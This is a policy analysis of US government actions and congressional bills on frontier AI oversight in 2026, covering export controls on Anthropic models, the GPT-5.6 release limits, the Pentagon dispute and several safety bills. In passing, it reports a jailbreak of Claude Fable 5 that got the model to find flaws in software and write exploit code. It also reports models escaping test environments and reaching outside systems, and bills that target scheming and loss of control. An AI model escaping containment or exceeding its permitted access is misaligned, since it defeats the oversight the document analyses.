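NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) is more optimistic about where the order might lead. It reads section 3(c) as ruling out an AI licensing agency, but argues that a benchmark that shows when a model has become dangerous is the "scaffolding" a mandatory system would need. It considers this a better basis for oversight than Biden's order, which tied its reporting requirement to computing power, while the new benchmark measures ability directly.

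That is a fair point about the method, at least for cyberattacks. But Congress can't easily build on work it knows little about. A company also needs to know whether a law applies to it, and a secret threshold makes that hard. Lawmakers could solve this by requiring the NSA to tell each developer the result for its model. The order already allows officials to share their assessments with developers, but only "as appropriate."

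The Congressional Research Service found that the order relies on existing budgets, which leaves it unclear how agencies will pay for some of the new work. Without staff to run its tests, an agency can't keep up with companies that release models every few months.

Other critics doubt that the process was ever voluntary. Weeks after the signing, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described it as an involuntary preapproval system in practice. The Center for American Progress, a think tank from a different political camp, agreed in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The center worried that a president could secretly give one party's national committee early access to a model before an election and refuse it to the other. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on dangerous models, but with public disclosure and court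 review.

Both think tanks judged the order by what officials did after Trump signed it. On June 12, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models from public use. Companies would almost certainly consider that when deciding whether to volunteer for testing.

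## Export controls and other security powers used on AI companies in 2026

The Trump administration restricted frontier AI developers three times in 2026 on security grounds. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, the Commerce Department cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models in June, and two weeks later the White House asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. The first two actions used powers that Congress had created for other purposes, and the third was a request that OpenAI had good reason to accept. Officials did not apply a published AI safety rule in any of the three cases.

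### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defense.

Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving any "foreign person," anywhere in the world, access to either model. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried a Bloomberg report. Americans could in theory have kept using the models. But Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply and could not reliably check users'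 nationality in real time, Gizmodo reported, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The reason came out through other channels. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way to jailbreak Fable, and Amazon's chief executive reportedly told federal officials. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes David Sacks's account of the government's side, in which the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls as a last resort after Anthropic refused. Sacks said the jailbreak was serious enough to help make a cyber weapon work.

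Anthropic disagreed with the government about the danger. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that Fable had found several vulnerabilities this way and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same task to eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the same demonstration.

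If those results are right, the order kept little from a hostile government that could have used Kimi instead. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an interest in the outcome. Officials could also reasonably worry that a trick that worked on one task would lead to others, though outsiders had little more than Sacks's description to judge that by.

An export control was an odd way to address this danger, because an American criminal can jailbreak a model as easily as a foreign criminal can, and the letter did not cover Americans. Americans lost access only because Anthropic couldn't distinguish them from foreign users.

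The restrictions ended in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos for a list of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). He reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On June 30 he dropped the license requirement for both models, and Fable returned the next day.

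Lutnick's final letter cited Anthropic's commitments to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on how to release current and future models. Commerce could bring back the license requirement if Anthropic did not meet these commitments, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026).

Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases, although it stopped more harmless coding requests too. It promised officials more early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, as well as computing power for government tests. Loesel had feared that a company waiting for approval would agree to almost anything, and Anthropic was losing sales and preparing to go public. But the promises were sensible, and some continued work already under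 way. Safety advocates want every frontier developer to make similar promises, whereas here one company made them under pressure and its competitors had no such obligations.

### When using a model counts as an export

Under the "deemed export" rule in US law, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. If an engineer in Seattle gives controlled chip designs to a visiting colleague from India, the law treats the designs as exported to India. The rule does not apply to technology shared with US citizens or permanent residents.

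Commerce usually publishes its controls, so exporters can look up what needs a license. It can also use an "is informed" letter to tell one company privately that it now needs a license, without public notice or a comment period. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, sometimes as a first step toward a public rule. Those letters named particular buyers, whereas the letter to Anthropic covered every foreigner in the world.

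The main legal question is whether someone who types a request into Fable and reads the reply has received an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls that interpretation "a considerable stretch." The user never sees the model's weights or source code. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside export controls, and it said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it.

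Commerce could answer that access lets a rival copy the model through distillation. But skilled programmers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, and the deemed export rule still excludes finished programs. Another problem is that the regulation Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users in a limited set of countries, such as China and Russia, while his letter also applied to a nurse in Canada.

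Rozenshtein finds the government's authority more plausible, because some of a model's answers, such as working attack code, might themselves count as controlled technology. That would give Commerce good reason to restrict dangerous answers, but it would justify cutting off all foreign users only if Anthropic's filters couldn't stop those answers. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet. Many members apparently doubted that existing law covered remote use.

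The administration had also given up a clearer legal basis when it rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, with its controls on model weights.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

After OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month, the White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy asked it to limit the launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI complied on June 26, while Fable was still offline. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI had thought it might have to release the model in stages, but had not expected the government to approve each customer and limit the launch to about 20 partners.

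OpenAI objected publicly in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), writing that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including cyber defenders. The company said it was cooperating because it considered this "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks."

Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that the administration approved a full launch on July 8 and that OpenAI released the model broadly the next day. The limits had lasted 13 days.

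OpenAI's announcement mentioned a request but no legal order, so these limits do not count as a binding rule. But the company's explanation suggests that it expected refusing to cause a longer delay than cooperating. Anthropic had reportedly turned down a request to withdraw Fable voluntarily, and then lost both models within hours of a letter, which would make the next request harder for any company to refuse.

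### The Pentagon's fight over limits on Claude

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began earlier and concerned limits the company itself had set. The Pentagon had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025, it demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to choose human targets on its own, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do.

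*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) recounts that on February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If the company refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might expose military systems to spying or sabotage. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

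Hegseth never used the act, which President Biden had relied on to make developers report their safety tests. In less than three years, officials had considered it both for learning about safeguards and for overriding a company's limits.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that defense contractors could not do any business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military. He made the designation formal on March 3.

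A government can refuse to buy a product whose terms it dislikes, but Hegseth also tried to cut Anthropic off from other companies' business. He relied on two procurement laws, and challenges under each go to a different court, so Anthropic sued in both.

On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it a fair chance to respond. The government had suggested that Anthropic could secretly interfere with Claude inside military systems, but dropped that argument once it became clear that the company had no such access. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust a company that had criticized it in the press. The Pentagon had also kept negotiating after the designation, telling Anthropic "we are very close here," which made it hard to believe that officials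 feared sabotage. Lin wrote that the department remained free to choose another supplier.

On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result for the designation under the other law. It ruled two to one that Hegseth had acted within the statute and the Constitution because assessing the risks of a new technology was part of his job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In April, the same judges had refused to suspend the designation while the case continued, after weighing the financial harm to one company against the danger of courts managing how the military gets AI during an armed conflict.

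The surviving designation bars Claude from the Pentagon's systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon, but contractors can still use Claude in their work for other customers.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In late November, Morse predicted that the court would agree, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

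The Pentagon has a serious argument about who should decide how the military uses its tools. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objected that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer was writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, but many people who distrust AI companies would also rather have elected officials decide how the military uses these tools. That is a reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, but it doesn't justify making a contractor stop using Claude for its payroll.

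The case shows a risk of presenting safety rules as national security measures. The government treated Anthropic's insistence on two safety limits as a threat to national security.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

Anthropic needed a license from June 12 to June 30. People disagree about whether every frontier developer now needs permission too. The Foundation for American Innovation and the Center for American Progress both think so. The Foundation for American Innovation complained in June that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. The Center for American Progress accepts that the restriction on Mythos may have been legitimate and that no single step created a licensing system. It bases its case on the whole sequence, from the Fable order to the GPT-5.6 approval and the unpublished framework.

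Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that the president could not have created a mandatory permit system in the June 2 order without a statute to support it, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. The Fable letter shows that this limit gives companies little protection. Commerce applied an existing statute to one developer, and the others could see what might happen to them.

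Defenders of case-by-case action can argue that it is fast. Amazon found the jailbreak within days of Fable's release, and a public rulemaking would have taken months. If the flaw had been as dangerous as Sacks believed, waiting even a week could have let attackers into a hospital's or bank's computer systems. Officials also lifted both restrictions fairly quickly.

That is a good argument for an emergency power, but such a power can still have published criteria and milder options. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government uses blunt tools because it has no standard process for judging risks and no proportionate remedies. For example, Commerce could have given Anthropic a week to block Amazon's technique while Fable stayed online with closer monitoring.

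"De facto licensing" describes the summer of 2026 fairly well for the strongest closed models, although, unlike in an ordinary licensing system, companies had no form to fill in and no standard to meet. In October, Conner was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models the framework covered and whether a developer could share one with foreign governments.

### Whether the limits help Chinese developers

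The race with China also became an argument against these restrictions. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that they could slow American companies and help Chinese rivals sell abroad. A bank in Singapore that builds its software on Fable can suddenly lose access because of a letter from the US government, but nobody can cut off its access to a Chinese open-weight model it has downloaded.

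*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes how competitors took advantage of the Fable order. The day after the order, the Chinese developer Z.ai released its open model GLM-5.2 and advertised "borderless" access. A Japanese laboratory promoted its own model as free of export control risk. The paper also reports that Chinese open models went from less than 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026.

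These figures don't show how many customers left because of the order. The growth on OpenRouter began long before June and is probably due in large part to low prices. OpenRouter's data also excludes customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Z.ai couldn't have trained a model so soon after the order, so the order gave it a way to promote a product it already had.

Graylin and Rosenwasser also worry about the order's effect on staff, because as many as 70 percent of technical employees at leading laboratories were born abroad. That figure overstates the order's reach, since the order exempted citizens and permanent residents. It still barred Anthropic's other foreign employees from the two models, possibly including people who could have helped fix the jailbreak.

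Neither Graylin nor Rosenwasser opposes regulation. They point out that China's industry has moved fast despite pre-launch reviews, and that more than 700 models had completed the required filing by the end of 2025. A foreign customer can plan around a 30-day test with known rules much more easily than around a sudden shutdown. So the fear of losing markets is a better argument against unpredictable powers than against published requirements.

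In May, the administration cut a voluntary review from 90 days to 30, partly for fear of losing the lead to China. In June, it took one of America's best models off the market for 18 days. The argument about competition with China had less influence once officials believed they faced an immediate danger and could act without a vote in Congress.

### How a statute would differ

| Question | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 letter | GPT-5.6 request | Surviving Pentagon designation |
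|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes a duty? | Anthropic | Nobody in law; OpenAI complied | Pentagon contractors, which can't use Claude in their work for the department |
| Legal instrument | Letter under export control law | Informal request | Decision under a procurement statute |
| Risks | Misuse by foreigners, mainly for cyberattacks | Mainly misuse for cyberattacks | A supplier's possible interference with military systems |
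| Penalty | Civil and criminal penalties | None stated | Loss of Pentagon business |
| Who can check compliance? | Commerce | The White House, which approved the customers | The Pentagon |
| How easily undone? | Commerce lifted it by letter and can reimpose it | Officials ended it after 13 days | The Pentagon can withdraw it, or a court can overturn it |

None of the three measures required developers to prevent loss of control. Only the Fable letter put a binding duty directly on a developer, and it lasted less than three weeks.

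Anthropic supports letting the government block unsafe models. It asked for "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts," and complained that the June order met none of these standards.

The biggest improvement from a well-written statute would be predictability. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), including whether other public models had the same abilities, whether Commerce had tested them all by the same standard, and what would persuade it to lift the restriction. A statute could answer much of this before a company released anything. Anthropic has proposed one possible standard, a scale for rating jailbreaks by how much they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they allow, and how easy they are to find and use.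 Developers would then know what they had to show, though they and officials would still argue about the scores.

A statute could also require officials to explain their restrictions. The public read the Fable letter because Bloomberg obtained a copy. The Center for American Progress wants a disclosure rule that would have required officials to reveal the restriction themselves. It also suggests letting Congress override such restrictions.

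Appeal rights were weakest under export control law, which exempts most Commerce decisions from the usual procedures for challenging a federal agency. A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the Fable order on June 23, arguing among other things that using a model is not an export. Commerce lifted the restrictions a week later, before a court could settle the question.

The Pentagon case shows that a statute can leave officials with a lot of discretion. Both procurement laws set conditions for calling a company a risk, and the government admitted in the San Francisco case that it had made procedural errors. Anthropic still waited six months for its first final ruling, then lost in the other court a month later. If Congress lets officials block a frontier model before justifying the decision, Congress will also need to set a deadline for the hearing, because a model can be out of date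 by the time its developer wins.

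## Frontier AI bills in Congress built on national security

Members of Congress have been proposing frontier AI bills based on national security since 2024. The first detailed bill, whose title referred to American dominance, would have given the Commerce Department 90 days to review a frontier model and the power to block it. Later bills relied less on rivalry with other countries. As of early December 2026, no bill imposing general safety duties on frontier developers appears to have left committee, whatever reasons its sponsors gave.

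### A licensing bill named for dominance

On December 19, 2024, Republican senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrats Jack Reed and Maggie Hassan, and independent Angus King introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). The bill would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department to vet models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

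1. The office designs a test, and the developer runs it on its own model.
2. Before releasing the model, the developer sends the office the results and a written notice.
3. The office can open a review, which it has to finish within 90 days.
4. If the safeguards are too weak, the office can prohibit the release. It has to explain why, and the developer can ask for a second review or appeal to the commerce secretary.

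Breaking the rules could cost a company up to $1 million a day. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years.

In their announcement, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, the sponsors called the evaluation a "take-home test." They compared the review to the government's vetting of foreign investments in American companies and promised a presumption of approval. The bill doesn't expressly require a developer to wait for the review to finish, although Commerce could have added that requirement by regulation.

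The sponsors made both the security argument and the competitive one. The bill's findings warn about terrorists and hostile governments, and another passage says American industry should "maintain an advantage over foreign adversaries." Romney said he wanted to address extreme risks "without hampering American innovation."

The bill covered only chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, and it prohibited the office from requiring tests for anything else. The sponsors used the same computing thresholds for models and data centers as President Biden's 2023 order, but they left out the risk of models evading human control, which the order had included. A model that deceived its developers could have passed if it gave no dangerous help with weapons or hacking. The office would have studied unforeseen risks and reported on them to Congress, but it could not have blocked a model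 because of them.

Critics of security framing expect this trade-off, in which a law grants strong powers but only over a short list of harms. The sponsors may have had other reasons for keeping the list short. Testers know more about measuring how much a model helps with a chemical weapon than about measuring its intentions, and a company can plan more easily for five named risks than for an open-ended list.

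The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker lists no action on the *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* (2024) after its introduction. The sponsors introduced it about two weeks before that Congress ended, and one of them, Mitt Romney, was retiring. The bill's failure is therefore poor evidence of whether a title about dominance could have won votes.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill

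Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* the following September. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing program and require every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part. The department could demand the model's code, training data and weights.

A developer that refused could not release its model and would owe at least $1 million for each day of the violation. The 2024 bill capped the fine at $1 million a day, but Hawley and Blumenthal set no maximum.

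The classified tests would measure how likely a model is to cause incidents such as weaponization by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and "significant erosion" of civil liberties, economic competition and labor markets. They would also cover loss of control and "scheming behavior," which the bill defines as a system deceiving the people who design or operate it, for example by hiding its true abilities.

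The definition of loss of control is very broad, covering both a system that subverts its own shutdown and one that "behaves contrary to its instruction." A chatbot that answers in English when its user asked for French would technically qualify. The department would have to decide which failures matter, and an industry lawyer could make that a major objection.

A more serious weakness is that the department would have no power to keep a model off the market because of its test results. It would give the developer a report on the risks and recommend ways to contain them. If testers found that a model tried to switch off its own monitoring, the developer could still release it after cooperating fully with the program. The 2024 bill would have let officials block a model, but they could not have required a test for this behavior.

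Hawley and Blumenthal meant the program to produce evidence for a permanent law. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for federal oversight, covering subjects such as licensing and monitoring of AI hardware. The program would also develop options for managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization." It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

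The bill's 10^26 threshold could become outdated well before then. The secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it. If better methods let a company train an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, the model would stay outside the program until Congress acted.

The duty to participate applies as soon as a developer starts training a model, so the department could examine a model that the company was using internally. But the ban applies only to releasing a model outside the company.

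The bill's opening statement puts national security first, then public safety, economic competitiveness, civil liberties and labor markets. It doesn't name China or promise to preserve an American lead. The bill is therefore better evidence of how a broad safety bill with a security argument fares than of how one about winning a race does.

The Senate Commerce Committee still had not acted on the bill a year after its introduction. Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some testing informally, and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it."

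### A unanimous vote on CAISI

House members agreed much more easily on what an agency should do. On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to write CAISI into law. The bill would make it harder for a future administration to close the center but would not require any developer to submit a model.

The bill would rename the Center for AI Standards and Innovation the Center for AI Security and Innovation. It would authorize $20 million a year through fiscal 2032, twice what the center received in 2026, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

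Obernolte thought $20 million was too little and proposed an amendment to provide $100 million, but withdrew it. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts the center could hire. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), committee chair Brian Babin supported more money but worried about hurting the bill's chances. The committee voted unanimously partly because it postponed the hardest question.

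The committee approved several related bills that day. One would have NIST set up a voluntary program for tracking flaws in AI systems, and another would have it develop voluntary resources for documenting models. None of the bills Roll Call described would impose a safety duty on frontier developers.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte also worked with Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a bill that would set binding rules for developers. They released a 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, on June 4. Seven weeks later, they and four colleagues introduced the frontier safety part separately as the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Three of the six sponsors were Republicans.

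Its duties increase with a developer's size. The money thresholds cover the previous 36 months and include a company's affiliates.

| Who is covered | Main duties added |
|---|---|
| Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents |
| Those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly outside audit; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
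| Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a government-licensed verifier that can examine records at any time |

The June draft set its threshold for "large" developers at $500 million in revenue for the previous year, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A laboratory that spent $3 billion on AI but had $100 million in revenue would have escaped the requirements for large developers. The July version covers such a laboratory, which is an improvement because a model can be dangerous before it makes money. The bill would let Commerce raise the thresholds by regulation but gives it no similar power to lower them.

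The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a material and foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident could involve a model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

Verifiers would judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough for the model's benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This could be a lenient standard. Suppose a model has a one in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $100 million, so a model with $1 billion in expected benefits could pass without further safeguards. The people who benefit may also not be the people who would suffer the damage.

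In an emergency, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office sets out the limits on this power. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts up to 90 days and needs a new written finding for each renewal. The secretary has to state the basis for the order and what would end it, and the developer can demand a quick hearing at which the secretary has to justify it. Disobeying an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

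Anthropic had none of these protections when it lost Fable 5 in June. The bill would also make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But officials could still cite a different danger, such as foreigners' access to controlled technology, so the clause might not have prevented the Fable letter.

The public would see redacted audit reports. But the bill would exempt the verifiers' assessments from freedom of information requests, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk (2026).

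Half of the sponsors mentioned American leadership or competitiveness when they announced the bill. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte said the bill would keep the United States the global leader in AI. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said innovation and guardrails were both "necessary to stay ahead of our adversaries." She also cited the OpenAI model that had just escaped its test environment, an incident that involved no foreign adversary.

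LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and lists no later action. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, called for a committee vote in September and new language on containing models. Rivalry with China was not the only obstacle, since some Democrats and safety groups disliked the bill's preemption of state laws.

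### Two bills for a kill switch

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a narrower bill on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. It would require developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown or other limits in an emergency, including a loss of control over a model.

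Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports penalties of up to $2 million a day for lacking a working switch and up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covers, so a reluctant administration could interpret it narrowly.

A shutdown power is easy to explain, but it would help only if someone noticed the problem in time. It also couldn't recall copies of open-weight or stolen models. Still, a developer required to prove it could stop its own systems would probably learn something useful from trying.

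In September Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, offered a milder version, the AI Emergency Button Act, under which companies, not the government, would control the switch. Kennedy thought this was the only kind of AI bill the Senate could pass soon. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that a broader bill would be "impossible" before the midterms and probably afterward too.

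The four bills with the most detailed duties for developers differ mainly in which risks they cover and what officials can do about a dangerous model.

| Bill | Risks | What officials could do about a dangerous model | Penalty | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, 2024 | Weapons and cyberattacks | Prohibit its release | Up to $1 million a day; prison | Expired |
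| Hawley–Blumenthal, 2025 | Weaponization, loss of control, scheming, and harm to infrastructure, civil liberties and jobs | Report the risks and recommend safeguards | At least $1 million a day | In committee |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Weapons, cyberattacks, serious autonomous crimes and loss of control | Temporarily restrict its development, release or internal use | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an order | In committee |
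| Lieu–Moran, July 2026 | Loss of control and other emergencies | Order a shutdown or other limits | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an order | Introduced |

### September 2026

In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, a former employer, of "gambling with our lives." *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed the next day that a Claude model had reached outside systems during a cybersecurity test, the fourth such incident. Other companies made similar disclosures, and OpenAI's cases included US and Australian government websites. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed.

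Lawmakers quickly used these events to promote existing bills. Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on theirs, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough." Their letter, quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), cited swarms of rogue AI agents that had hacked public websites. Lieu also promoted the kill-switch bill, and some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the coming recess until lawmakers had passed safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*).

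Johnson answered that a moratorium would make America lose its "edge to China," although neither the Hawley–Blumenthal bill nor the kill-switch bill proposed one. He signaled that the House would not act before leaving for a six-week recess that ran past Election Day.

In a post on September 14, President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "HOAX." He added that President Xi had just announced that China would do "absolutely nothing to stand in the way of AI." Security arguments are unlikely to persuade a president who rejects both the danger and any delay. Republican Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina objected to the word "hoax," though he wanted industry to take the lead on regulation.

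On September 16 Kennedy asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, but Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill* (Bolt, 2026), which supports the objection, reports that Paul cited risks and the need to understand AI regulation better. Two weeks later, Ted Cruz blocked Senator Mark Warner's safety bill. The Senate passed two other Warner bills around then, including one on health care cybersecurity, according to Belmore.

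Republican senators, these defeats show, would block even a fellow Republican's bill that left companies in control of the switch. But one objection was enough to block a bill, so it's unclear from these defeats what a majority wanted.

Senate Majority Leader John Thune had meanwhile been negotiating a broader bill with Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. According to a Reuters report summarized in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the bill would have given developers a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. It would also have let the government block some unsafe models and let companies challenge those decisions in federal court.

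These terms were surprisingly strong for talks that included two Republican leaders. But nobody had published a text, and the senators were still discussing how much power the government should have. Cruz described the subject as catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats," a shorter list than any of the four bills above contains. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models.

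On September 29, the day Cruz objected to Warner's bill, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the negotiations had stalled. Cruz said that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement" and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election. He had also canceled a committee session before the August recess to concentrate on child safety. The reported disputes were about who would run the tests and how much power officials would have, and did not depend on an argument about China.

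### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January, which changes who can stop a bill. Johnson will no longer set the House schedule. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker, has cited Trahan's bill as an example of the party's work on AI. In the Senate, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, would normally replace Cruz as its chair. She wants strong federal standards and independent testing, and opposes a light-touch approach.

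Before the election, Lieu privately urged Democratic leaders to create a bipartisan House committee on AI if they won. A select committee can hold hearings and keep attention on a subject, but it usually can't send legislation to the floor by itself.

The new majority can hold hearings and votes that Republican leaders avoided, but it still needs Republican support to make law. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Trump also remains president, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber.

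The first bills after the election were stronger than those of the summer. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues noted that this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration was already doing.

Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act and dropped its preemption of stronger state laws. Obernolte had not formally signed on to the new version, though he and Trahan were still talking. The original version had presented a single national standard as a benefit to developers, so the bill may lose Republican support without preemption.

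Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. It would require models to meet government safety standards before release or internal use and make developers liable when their models harm other people through unintended actions. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a company increases its models' abilities and require a set level of human oversight. Officials could use that power to stop a company from fully automating its AI research.

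This draft would be hard to present mainly as a way to beat China, because it lets officials slow the leading AI developers. A supporter could still defend it on security grounds, because the first country to automate AI research might also be the first to lose control of the resulting AI. Hashim and colleagues called it the strongest of the three proposals and the only bipartisan one.

The outgoing Congress has until early January to finish its work. A frontier AI rule is more likely to pass as part of the annual defense bill than as a separate bill. By mid-October the House had passed one version of the defense bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). But the AI security provisions in the drafts mainly concern the Pentagon and its contractors.

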